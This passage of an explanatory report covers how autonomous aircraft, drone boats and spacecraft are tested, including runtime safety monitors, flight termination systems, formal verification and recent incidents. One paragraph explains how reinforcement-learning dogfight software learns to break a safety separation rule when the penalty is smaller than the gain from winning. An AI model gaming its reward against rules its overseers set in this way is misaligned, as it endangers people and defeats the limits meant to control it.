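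These figures assume that the aircraft approaches head-on, that there is no wind and that it rolls into the turn instantly. The first assumption is cautious, because the small aircraft needs only about 20 metres if it approaches at 30 degrees to the boundary. The other two make the margin too small. A wind of 10 metres a second towards the boundary pushes the aircraft outwards as it turns, so it has to turn well past parallel before it stops getting closer. The margin it needs rises from 86 metres to about 155. Taking two seconds to roll steadily into the turn would add roughly another 20 metres.

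A single fixed margin is therefore either unsafe on a windy day or wasteful on most other flights. The monitor can instead simulate its fallback from the aircraft's current position, speed and heading, and intervene only when the simulated path comes close to a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe such a monitor, called Guardrails. Its fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction is shorter. It finds the smallest margin *h* between the simulated path and any limit, and then mixes two commands:

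actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The designer chooses *β*, which sets how sharply the fallback takes effect. If *β* is 0.1 per metre, the fallback makes up less than 1% of the command with 50 metres to spare, 37% with 10 metres, and all of it when no margin is left. The pilot keeps partial control near the limit, and control does not jump back and forth between the pilot and the fallback.

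The team flew Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 test scenarios over five flights at Edwards. A human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them.

In another test, the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g. Guardrails never commanded more than the limit, but the aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a g because its controls took time to respond. The team's model, which treats the aircraft as a single point in still air, had predicted no overshoot. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes. That is reasonable for a limit set for the pilot's comfort, but a similarly small error could matter for a separation limit with no margin.

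### Ending a flight without a human command

Because a missile that goes off course usually cannot circle at a holding point, ranges fit it with a *flight termination system*, which ends the flight before the missile can reach people outside the cleared area. Traditionally, a safety officer watches the missile's track and sends the command by radio, which requires ground equipment within line of sight. An *autonomous flight termination system* applies its rules on board and can end the flight without a command from the ground. Despite the name, it is strictly an automatic system, because its rules are fixed.

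*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, ITEA Journal, 2026) reports a trial of one such system. Its decisions come from software developed for the US Space Force. On 13 September 2025, the team flew it on a crewed NASA aircraft from the Armstrong Flight Research Center at Edwards. The aircraft stood in for a missile, so the system could issue termination commands without destroying anything.

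Before the flight, the team loaded a file of boundaries and rules. The system had to command termination if the aircraft crossed a boundary or lost satellite navigation for too long. It also had to disable itself when the aircraft passed a "gate", a line on the planned route beyond which the rules no longer required termination. The team deliberately flew the aircraft across the boundaries and simulated a loss of GPS. Agte and colleagues report that the system responded correctly every time. The radio link returned more than 99.99% of the data, with brief losses when the banking aircraft blocked its own antenna.

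The trial cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods. Agte and colleagues do not give the actual cost or the number of times the aircraft crossed a boundary. The flight is good evidence that the system can detect a breach, choose the right command and send it, but it provides much less evidence about a real missile, which flies faster, vibrates more and has to respond to the command.

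Agte and colleagues note that autonomous safety systems are already in use on vertical launches but not yet widely in military missile tests. SpaceX first relied on one for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. A launch that stays on course can only show that the system does not fire without cause, so a long run of successful launches is little evidence of how it would handle a bad one. On the first full Starship test flight, in April 2023, the rocket lost control and the system correctly activated, but its action was too weak to end the flight promptly, and SpaceX reported an unexpected delay before the vehicle broke up.

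The missile system and the F-16 system respond to failed sensors in opposite ways. A missile whose position has been unknown for too long might be heading anywhere, so ending the flight is the cautious choice. The F-16's system must not activate if equipment it depends on has failed, because a false reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Engineers therefore cannot choose one response to bad data that is safe for all vehicles.

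### What engineers can prove about a monitor

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a design meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers, whereas testing can only sample those cases. Proving much about a large autonomous system is rarely practical, but a monitor can be small enough to verify. The Department of Defense guidebook lists several formal verification techniques, and a team could use three of them on different parts of a monitor.

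*Model checking* suits the state machine. The four states suggested for the Edwards mission, combined with a yes-or-no value for each of the four limits and another for whether the pilot has asked for control, give 4 × 2⁴ × 2, or 128 situations. A computer can examine all of them and every move between them. The team could check that the autonomy never keeps control after a limit is broken, that it never regains control without the test director, and that the pilot can take over from any state. The check might also expose a gap in the rules. If an aircraft crosses a boundary and comes too close to another aircraft at the same moment, the two responses could send it to different holding points.

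*Theorem proving* can show that a fallback stays within the limits, given equations for how the aircraft moves. *Static analysis* examines the program without running it and can find faults such as two parts of the software waiting for each other to finish.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the great advantage of this approach is that the proof does not depend on the autonomy, so it gets no harder as the autonomy becomes more complex, and developers can update the autonomy without repeating the proof. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues also removed the need to verify the fallback controller in advance. Their monitor checks each recovery plan during operation, before the vehicle needs it, and keeps the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s and sometimes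 gave unsafe commands, but the team proved that the aircraft would not collide.

Every such proof applies to a model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. The g-limit test on the X-62A showed this on a small scale. Engineers can allow for a range of winds or sensor errors in the model, but a wider range requires larger margins. A monitor that predicts a path usually checks it only at separate points, so the path could in principle cross a limit between two of them.

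Scheidt and colleagues wrote in 2015 that TACE provided "guaranteed safe testing". They were still developing the formal tools meant to support that guarantee, so it rested on laboratory tests and a limited number of flights.

### Whether a monitor reduces the evidence needed

The guidebook claims that when a programme uses a validated monitor, "the strength of evidence required for certification is relaxed." Its reasoning is that the monitor will prevent unacceptable actions, so testers need only show that the autonomy operates within agreed levels of risk.

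A monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that an autonomous system will stay within a stated limit. Suppose a programme will accept one boundary breach in 100,000 flights. Without a monitor, testers would have to show that the autonomy itself is that reliable. With a monitor that fails only once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the autonomy can head for the boundary once in 100 flights and the programme will still meet its target, and a team can realistically test for that rate.

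The calculation multiplies the two failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the autonomy and the monitor use the same GPS receiver, and it reports a position 200 metres too far inside the range. Because of this error, the autonomy flies over the boundary and the monitor fails to intervene. The chance that both fail is then close to the chance of a bad GPS reading, however reliable the monitor's software is.

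Engineers can reduce this risk with a second, independent source of position. They can also check that sensors are still sending data and that the values are plausible, although an error that grows slowly may pass both checks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception by running a simpler, more trustworthy method alongside the machine-learning software that interprets sensor data. This helps with objects that both methods can detect, but neither method can detect an object that no sensor picked up.

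An unsafe fallback also undermines the claim. If the two aircraft at Edwards had crossed paths on the way to their holding points, the response to one near pass could have caused another. A holding point that was clear at take-off may be occupied twenty minutes later. The designers of the F-16 system tried to anticipate such problems by listing situations in which it must not act, including landing, aerial refuelling and flight at very low speed. Engineers cannot prove that such a list is complete, although they can prove that a monitor follows it.

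The monitor also does nothing about harms that its limits don't cover. For example, two aircraft could neglect their search to follow the same vehicle without breaking any of the Watchdog's limits, so it would not intervene.

Developers can also add mission limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a simulated car could still complete its mission after its next action. The car has to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within a budget. The study tested six versions of the system with a faulty planner, including one with no monitor and one that checked only the vehicle's safety, and ran each version 108 times. A similar monitor for the two aircraft could check whether enough battery remained to finish the search. This would catch one kind of harm that the Watchdog misses, but only if developers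 had anticipated that harm and specified a limit for it.

The guidebook's section on runtime assurance is more cautious than its claim about evidence. It calls defining the safety boundary "a significant challenge" and notes that the monitor itself needs verification. Hobbs and colleagues say that a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace that confidence. It makes sense to apply the guidebook's claim to each limit separately. A team with a validated boundary monitor can accept weaker evidence that the autonomy will stay on the range, but it still needs as much evidence as before that the aircraft will search properly and follow the right vehicle.

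### What a takeover hides

A takeover also removes evidence about the autonomy. When the Watchdog sent the two aircraft away from the target at Edwards, the joining aircraft might have been about to turn aside by itself or fly straight on. The flight record cannot show which, because the autonomy never made its next decision in that situation. This complicates any statistics drawn from the flights, since counting the run as a failure may understate the software's performance and leaving it out would overstate it.

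Testers can recover some of the missing evidence by leaving the autonomy running after the takeover and connecting it to a simulated aircraft that continues from the same position, while the real one flies to its holding point. They can also replay the moment many times in simulation with slightly different winds and message delays. Both methods require a simulator that is accurate at close range, where small errors matter most.

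Testers can also fly the vignette first with a simulated partner. The joining aircraft can then break the separation limit without endangering anything, so the test director can turn off that limit and let the run continue. The boundary and platform limits have to stay on, because the joining aircraft is still real.

A monitor that takes over at the last safe moment lets testers see more of the autonomy's behaviour than one with a generous margin, but it has less room for a gust or a late message. A monitor that blends commands, as Guardrails does, may alter the aircraft's path slightly for several seconds without taking over completely, so an analyst who looks only at the track could credit the autonomy with a turn that the monitor made. The flight log therefore has to record both the command that the autonomy requested and the one that the aircraft received.

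## Testing combat aircraft and uncrewed vessels

Large programmes combine simulation, live ranges and runtime monitors in a *build-up*, a series of tests on progressively more realistic vehicles. Engineers try to change only a few things at each step, so that a failure has few possible causes. In recent American tests of combat aircraft and drone boats, the best-known failures mostly began in autopilots, control modes and the connections between systems, rather than in the tactical decisions that the testers set out to examine. This pattern may be misleading, because crashes are hard to hide, while the armed services can keep poor tactical decisions secret.

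### From a simulator to the final vehicle

A team could take the mission with two aircraft and a target through four steps:

| Step | What is real | What the team can now find out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The decision-making software | How its choices vary over thousands of different conditions |
| Small drones | Weather, radios and an onboard computer | Whether the software copes with gusts, late messages and limited computing power |
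| Surrogate platform | Speed and sensors close to those of the final vehicle | Whether the software decides quickly enough and can use real sensor data |
| Final vehicle | The airframe, autopilot and equipment that will enter service | Whether all the parts work together |

A surrogate is useful mainly because testers already know how it flies. If an aircraft with thousands of flight hours suddenly turns too wide, they can suspect the new software. On a new aircraft, the fault could just as easily be in the controls or the engineers' model of the wing. A surrogate converted from a crewed aircraft can also carry pilots, who can switch off the software and land.

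The US Air Force first tested the link between fighter pilots and uncrewed jets with a surrogate drone. An F-22 pilot sent commands in flight to an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, according to Particle.news' *Air Force CCA Program Enters Weapons Testing as F-22–Drone Teaming Advances*. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44, one of the new jets the service is buying, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*. If the later test had gone wrong, engineers would already have had some evidence that a pilot could direct a drone while flying a fighter.

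### The simulated dogfights of 2020

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme, tested software first in simulation and then in a real fighter aircraft. It focused on dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Dogfights suit this kind of test because each side constantly responds to the other, and because a fight lasts only a few minutes and usually has a clear winner.

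In August 2020, at the end of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, software from Heron Systems, a small company, fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The software won all five fights, but it received the exact position and speed of its opponent, which no real sensor provides. It also often scored hits in head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules forbid because the two aircraft may collide. The Washington Times (2024) noted that developers had not yet trained the software to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

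The same training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) from each other. Human pilots learn such rules before they practise dogfighting, but software trained by reinforcement learning follows a rule only if breaking it lowers its score. For example, the software might earn 100 points for a win and lose 50 for coming within 500 feet. If flying that close raises its chance of winning from 30% to 90%, it learns to break the rule because the average gain of 60 points exceeds the 50-point penalty.

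A penalty of more than 100 points would remove the incentive, because a better chance of winning can never be worth more than 100. But the software could still break the rule by mistake, for example when its opponent does something that never happened in training. A very large penalty can also teach the software to avoid the fight altogether. Developers therefore have reason to combine training penalties with separate limits on the aircraft.

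### Live flights against a crewed F-16

In early December 2022, the developers loaded their software into the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew the Guardrails tests, and made several flights over several days. Less than three years earlier, the programme's software was flying only simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* explains that the Air Force had until then kept machine learning out of flight control because of the high risk and the lack of independent control.

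The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, DefenseScoop (2024) reports. The U.S. Air Force says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. Such rapid change helps development because engineers can correct a fault and fly again soon afterwards. But the 21 flights did not all test the same software, so a team working at this speed has to repeat its old simulated tests on every new version.

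The team flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose encounters. In a defensive fight, the software-controlled aircraft starts with an opponent behind it and tries to get away. In an offensive one, it chases the opponent and has to avoid a collision. In both cases, the two aircraft start in roughly the same direction, so the gap between them closes slowly. In a nose-to-nose encounter, their speeds add, which leaves much less time to correct a mistake.

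In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, presumably their combined speed, which would close that distance in 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could turn the software off, but a person needs much of that time to notice a problem and move a hand. At the closest points, safety would have depended mostly on the planned separation and the aircraft's automatic protections.

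AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over. This is good evidence that the software could manoeuvre against a live, responsive opponent without creating an emergency. The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose who won, so this does not show whether the software fought well. They could easily have published a win rate, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes several engagements against standard F-16s.

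Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said after the December 2022 flights that there had been no major problems but some differences from the simulator, TweakReviews reports. Such differences often come from how the aircraft responds to its controls. When software reverses a roll command several times a second, a simulated aircraft may respond instantly, while a real one is still rolling left when the command to roll right arrives. The Guardrails g-limit test later showed a similar lag on the X-62A.

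### The X-62A and autonomous F-16s since 2023

Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall while software flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. The flight was a strong sign of official confidence, but it added little technical evidence because the X-62A had already flown with a safety pilot on board.

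The tests of April 2026 added a new requirement that the software find its target with a real sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that, in a programme called HAVE HEAT, the software used data from an infrared pod to make 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. An infrared sensor detects a target's heat and measures its direction accurately, but it does not measure distance directly. Unlike the simulated fighters of 2020, the software therefore had to estimate the distance, perhaps by turning the aircraft and measuring how the target's direction changed.

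Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, writes that the intercepts took place in real time against live targets, but does not mention whether the targets tried to escape. If they flew straight, the flights tested the sensor and the pursuit but not the software's response to an opponent.

In a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, engineers installed autonomy software from an outside supplier and tested improved safety rules that stop the software breaking limits set by its users. The combined team finished all ground tests for both programmes within three months. The next stage of the upgrade will add modern data links and a radar, which measures distance directly.

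The X-62A is a single research aircraft, so the Air Force has also modified other F-16s under a project called VENOM. The U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* describes the X-62A as a platform for developing new software and VENOM as a way to test autonomy in operational settings. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that piloted flights and autonomy tests of the VENOM aircraft had begun by July 2026. With several similar aircraft, testers can check whether software that works on one also works on another with slightly different sensors or wear. They can also fly two together, as in the Edwards mission, but at fighter speed.

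### Two new jets and several suppliers

*Collaborative combat aircraft* are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from the fighters' pilots. The Air Force has been testing two designs. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew on 31 October, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). The "Y" marks a prototype, and the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.

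Each aircraft has two layers of software. *Flight autonomy*, which includes the autopilot, handles basic flying. *Mission autonomy* receives simple directions from a person and chooses manoeuvres to carry them out. If a pilot tells the jet to patrol an area, the mission autonomy picks the route and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. The Air Force buys the mission autonomy separately and owns the standard that connects it to the aircraft, so it can change suppliers without buying new jets.

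RTX Collins and Shield AI were the first suppliers to fly their mission software, on the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A respectively. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the flights as a demonstration that mission software need not depend on a particular aircraft. The flights are good evidence that each pairing works. Swapping the software between the two aircraft would be a stronger test of that independence, because software could follow the standard and still rely on some characteristic of the aircraft its developers know best.

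The pairing also makes it hard to compare suppliers. If the YFQ-44A reached its targets sooner, the cause could be better decisions by Shield AI's software or a faster aircraft. The two effects are aliased, as in a fractional factorial design, and flying both programs on both aircraft would separate them. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) reports that Anduril has since flown its own software on the prototypes too. With three programs and two aircraft, there are six pairings to test.

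In November 2026, Shield AI's software flew several of the jets in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Like the two small aircraft at Edwards, jets in formation have to share information and avoid each other, but because they fly faster, the same delay in a position report causes a much larger error.

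The weapons tests also proceeded in stages. Engineers first flew the YFQ-44A with inert missiles attached to check its handling, then tested the data link between aircraft and missile in simulation. In July 2026, the jet fired a missile over the Mojave Desert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The missile was inert and the target existed only as data, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The test could therefore show that the missile left the aircraft cleanly and the command sequence worked, but not that the missile would hit an evading aircraft. By early December, the YFQ-42 had also launched a missile, from an internal bay, according to Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026).

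The Air Force says only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. One of its generals said the tests showed that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if a person makes the decision and the aircraft performs the steps that follow. Testers then have to examine the interval between the pilot's approval and the weapon's release. If a friendly aircraft crosses the line of fire four seconds after approval, either the jet needs a rule that makes it stop or the pilot needs enough time to cancel.

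In April 2026, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, who were neither engineers nor test pilots, flew the YFQ-44A in a series of sorties from Edwards. U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) presents this as a move towards having operators lead experiments earlier. In July, the unit took both designs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Its commander said the aim was to operate "outside of a traditional test environment", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026).

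Typical users often do things that a test engineer would not, such as repeating an order because nothing seemed to happen. But an exercise designed to refine procedures is less controlled than a test flight. If the weather, the orders and the software version all change between sorties, the team will learn that a problem exists but may struggle to find its cause.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near a General Atomics airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), General Atomics attributed the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights had resumed by 21 May.

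Mistakes about weight matter most at low speed. A wing's lift grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft's take-off speed grows with the square root of its weight. If the autopilot uses a weight that is 10% too low, it will calculate a take-off speed about 5% too low. If the centre of gravity, the point where the aircraft would balance, is further back than the autopilot calculates, a command that should raise the nose gently will raise it too far, and the aircraft may stall. General Atomics' statement does not give the size or direction of the error, so either problem could have contributed.

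The fault was in the flight autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the autopilot is separate from the mission software that Shield AI and Collins were developing. The crash is therefore not evidence that the mission software made a bad decision. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that General Atomics' president traced the fault to an autopilot newly designed for this aircraft. Flights on an older drone with its own autopilot could not have revealed the fault, which shows a limit of surrogate testing. A runtime monitor that sent its recovery commands through the same faulty autopilot could not have saved the aircraft either.

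Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force official in charge of the programme, said that it "was and is set up to learn", even from failure. The Air Force argues that it is better to take risks in testing than in operations. That is reasonable when nobody is on board and several more aircraft are available. Flights of the YFQ-44A continued during the six-week pause. But weight and balance calculations are among the oldest in aviation, and ground tests exist partly to catch mistakes in them. Because the error was a conventional one, the programme learned little about autonomous decisions from the loss of the aircraft.

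### Drone boats off California

The US Navy had a series of failures in 2025 while testing small uncrewed boats. As with the new jets, one company often built the vehicle and another supplied the autonomy software, so engineers had to look for faults across both companies' systems.

More than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software failed during an exercise off California in May, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

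The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said that such problems are typical of weapons development, that its engineers were making progress and that the incidents did not reveal an underlying flaw in its technology. The sailors' warning is consistent with Anduril's defence, because a configuration consists of adjustable values that can be wrong even when the program is sound. But a fault that disables a dozen boats at once is serious whatever its source. Boats with identical settings can all fail for the same reason, so sending more of them does not protect against such a fault.

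On 23 June, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat near Channel Islands Harbor when the drone suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention, and the Navy ended the test early, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

The most detailed description is an account reposted by the blog Isegoria in *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*. According to this account, the boat was running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, and crews were supposed to leave the autonomy off until the boats were well out to sea. Somehow it came on during the tow. The software had a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object, so the boat tried to get away from the one towing it. The captain had no way to take control.

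If this account is right, the software followed its rule correctly, but the rule could not work because a boat on a 20-metre line cannot get 80 metres from the boat towing it. The software either could not represent being under tow or had not received that information. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* instead attributes the acceleration to an inadvertent command. The two accounts may describe the same event, since such a command could have switched the autonomy on, but neither establishes that it did.

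The following month, two drone boats, one built by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic, collided in another trial. Video shows a black boat approaching a motionless grey one at high speed and hitting it, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Stopping is often a sensible fallback for a faulty boat, but it is safe only if other vessels can detect the stopped boat and go round it.

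Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed both the June and July accidents on software failures combined with human error. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. Unlike a lost radio link, these breakdowns can occur between two systems on the same boat. For example, one program might display "autonomy off" when it has sent the other a shutdown command but received no confirmation.

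A team investigating the towing accident would have to examine several faults separately. The command that started the autonomy may have come from a person or from a failed exchange between programs. The autonomy's design was at fault because its distance rule made no exception for a tow. The towboat captain also had no control, which was a fault in the test arrangements. Better decision-making software would fix only the distance rule. A switch that physically disconnects the autonomy from the engine during a tow would have prevented the accident however the autonomy was started.

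Hardware can also fail when software is not at fault. TechCrunch's report describes a mechanical problem that damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's name for the YFQ-44A, during testing in the summer of 2025. A tally of "autonomous system failures" that included both this and the capsized boat would be a very poor measure of the reliability of autonomous decisions.

### Measuring trust and teamwork

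A pilot who does not trust an uncrewed partner will keep checking it and may take over unnecessarily, while one who trusts it too much may not notice a mistake. Researchers therefore try to measure whether a pilot's trust matches the machine's reliability.

The simplest way to measure pilots' trust is a questionnaire in which they rate statements such as "the system is dependable" on a scale. Answers are easy to collect, but people do not always behave as they say they will, so researchers also record what pilots do, including how often they take over and how well they perform another task while the machine is flying. A pilot who keeps looking up from the other task probably does not fully trust the machine, even if they rated it as dependable.

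ACE's researchers combined this approach with measurements of pilots' physical responses. At the University of Iowa, pilots flew in an L-29 jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. Software generated the manoeuvres and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out, but to the pilot in the back, the software seemed to be flying. This let researchers study reactions to the software in a real aircraft before giving it control. Heart rate and similar signals are difficult to interpret because a hard turn raises them even when the pilot trusts the software completely.

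Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested trust and performance in the same experiment. Participants at a computer directed a group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent suggested two plans and recommended one. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. The agent gave only basic information about its plans in one block, added its reasoning in another, and added both its reasoning and the outcomes it expected in the third.

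The agent's main recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block, because the agent lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted the main recommendation would have been right in only 15 of the 24 missions. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as it gave them more information, and their workload and response time did not increase.

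The agent was equally unreliable in all three blocks, so the increase in trust did not come from better recommendations. Participants also made better choices, which suggests that the explanations did not lead them to accept bad advice. Trust ratings alone could not have ruled that out, which is a strong reason for test teams to include deliberate mistakes and to measure decisions as well as opinions. The experiment is weaker evidence about fighter pilots, who have to make similar judgements while flying, often with only seconds to decide.

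Under contracts of June 2026, the U.S. Air Force will pay a supplier the full licence fee for the software in its new jets only if the software meets operators' needs and reflects their feedback, according to the service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. This gives suppliers a good reason to fix what frustrates pilots. It may also penalise good but unfamiliar manoeuvres, as expert judging can, unless the Air Force records each mission's outcome alongside the pilots' ratings.

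*USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that by 3 December 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. The drones are due to join crewed fighters in a combined attack, which will give the pilots more to rate. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit said that pilots gain trust in the aircraft through such small steps, and that those lessons would matter as much as finding out whether the radio works.

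## Testing spacecraft that cannot be rehearsed in place

Pilots can learn to trust the jets at Emerald Flag in small steps because the jets land after each flight, and engineers can inspect them and fly them again. Most spacecraft never return, so a team preparing for a Moon landing or an asteroid encounter usually has one vehicle and one attempt. No test range on Earth has the same gravity, light and terrain as the destination.

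Distance makes spacecraft difficult to supervise. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe was about 96 million kilometres from Earth when it tested autonomous control software in May 1999, so a radio signal took more than five minutes each way. Satellites in low orbit are much closer, but they spend most of the day out of contact. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) reports that they typically have eight ten-minute contacts a day, which is less than 6% of the time.

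Spacecraft therefore carry a form of runtime monitor called *fault protection*. If it detects a dangerous condition, it puts the craft into *safe mode*, shutting down non-essential equipment, pointing the solar panels at the Sun and waiting for instructions. A satellite in a stable orbit can wait like this for days. But a lander a few kilometres above the Moon has only minutes of fuel and falls if its engine stops, so safe mode cannot protect it from a decision that the testers failed to anticipate.

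### From simulation to flight

Spacecraft teams usually build up their evidence in this order:

1. *Software simulation.* Ordinary computers run the autonomy against a simulated spacecraft, often faster than real time.
2. *Hardware testbeds.* The same software runs on a copy of the flight computer, connected to spare flight equipment where the team has any. These tests run in real time, and several projects may have to share one testbed.
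3. *Ground analogues.* The team takes a vehicle to a place on Earth that resembles its destination. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has an outdoor yard of sand and rocks for its Mars rovers. It also tested a robot for exploring icy moons on Canada's Athabasca Glacier in 2022 and 2023, according to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*.
4. *Staged activation.* After launch, operators switch on one function at a time, in quiet periods when a mistake would do little harm.
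5. *Comparison with predictions.* The team gives the same inputs to a copy of the software on the ground and compares its output with the data that the spacecraft sends back.

The steps before launch all depend on assumptions about what the spacecraft will encounter. In the flights described below, those assumptions were often wrong in a detail nobody had considered important.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

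Remote Agent was the software that took control of Deep Space 1 in 1999. Operators gave it goals for a period of time, and it worked out the commands. A planner produced a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to identify faults.

The Remote Agent team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of its most realistic testbeds, so it arranged the work as a pyramid. The bottom level used cheap computers with simple simulators to run hundreds of variations on the planned mission, some at seven times real-time speed. The middle level used a testbed with a flight-type computer to run six scenarios with the most likely and most damaging failures. The top level used spare flight hardware to run only the planned mission and a few safety checks. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues,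 1999) reports that the bottom level exposed more than 800 bugs in six months and the middle level none. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) gives a much lower count of 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months, but also reports that the cheap testbeds found most of them.

The team tested the planner with a covering array, a set of tests that included every pair of values for any two parameters. These tests found most of the known bugs, but from January 1999 new ones turned up outside the formal tests. In most of these cases, the planner worked correctly but ran out of time before it found a plan. The testers had assumed that the spacecraft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The project had also shortened the experiment from six days to two, which removed the slack between activities. One fault depended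 on particular values of three continuous quantities, and testing pairs of values cannot reliably find such faults.

The team then studied the planner's model by hand and identified 25 moments when a new plan would take a different shape. It ran 88 tests at or around those moments and found two more bugs. RAPT automated much the same search 18 years later.

#### What model checking found

In 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center examined part of the executive with the model checker SPIN. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took them about twelve person-weeks. SPIN then tried every order in which the tasks in the model could take their steps, usually in under 20 seconds. It found five errors. One only wasted time, but the other four were faults in how parallel tasks interacted, which the developers said testing would probably have missed.

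Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on Monday 17 May 1999. Data from the probe soon showed the planner searching in a different order from the one the team had seen on the ground. The cause was harmless. The spacecraft and the testbed had different files of asteroid targets, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, and it solved it correctly. On Tuesday morning, however, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule. Two tasks in the executive had stopped, each waiting for the other, a condition known as a *deadlock*. It happened like this:

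1. Task A checked a counter for new messages from task B and found none.
2. Before task A went to sleep, task B sent a message and the counter went up.
3. Task A had already made its check, so it went to sleep anyway.
4. Task B waited for a reply that only task A could send.

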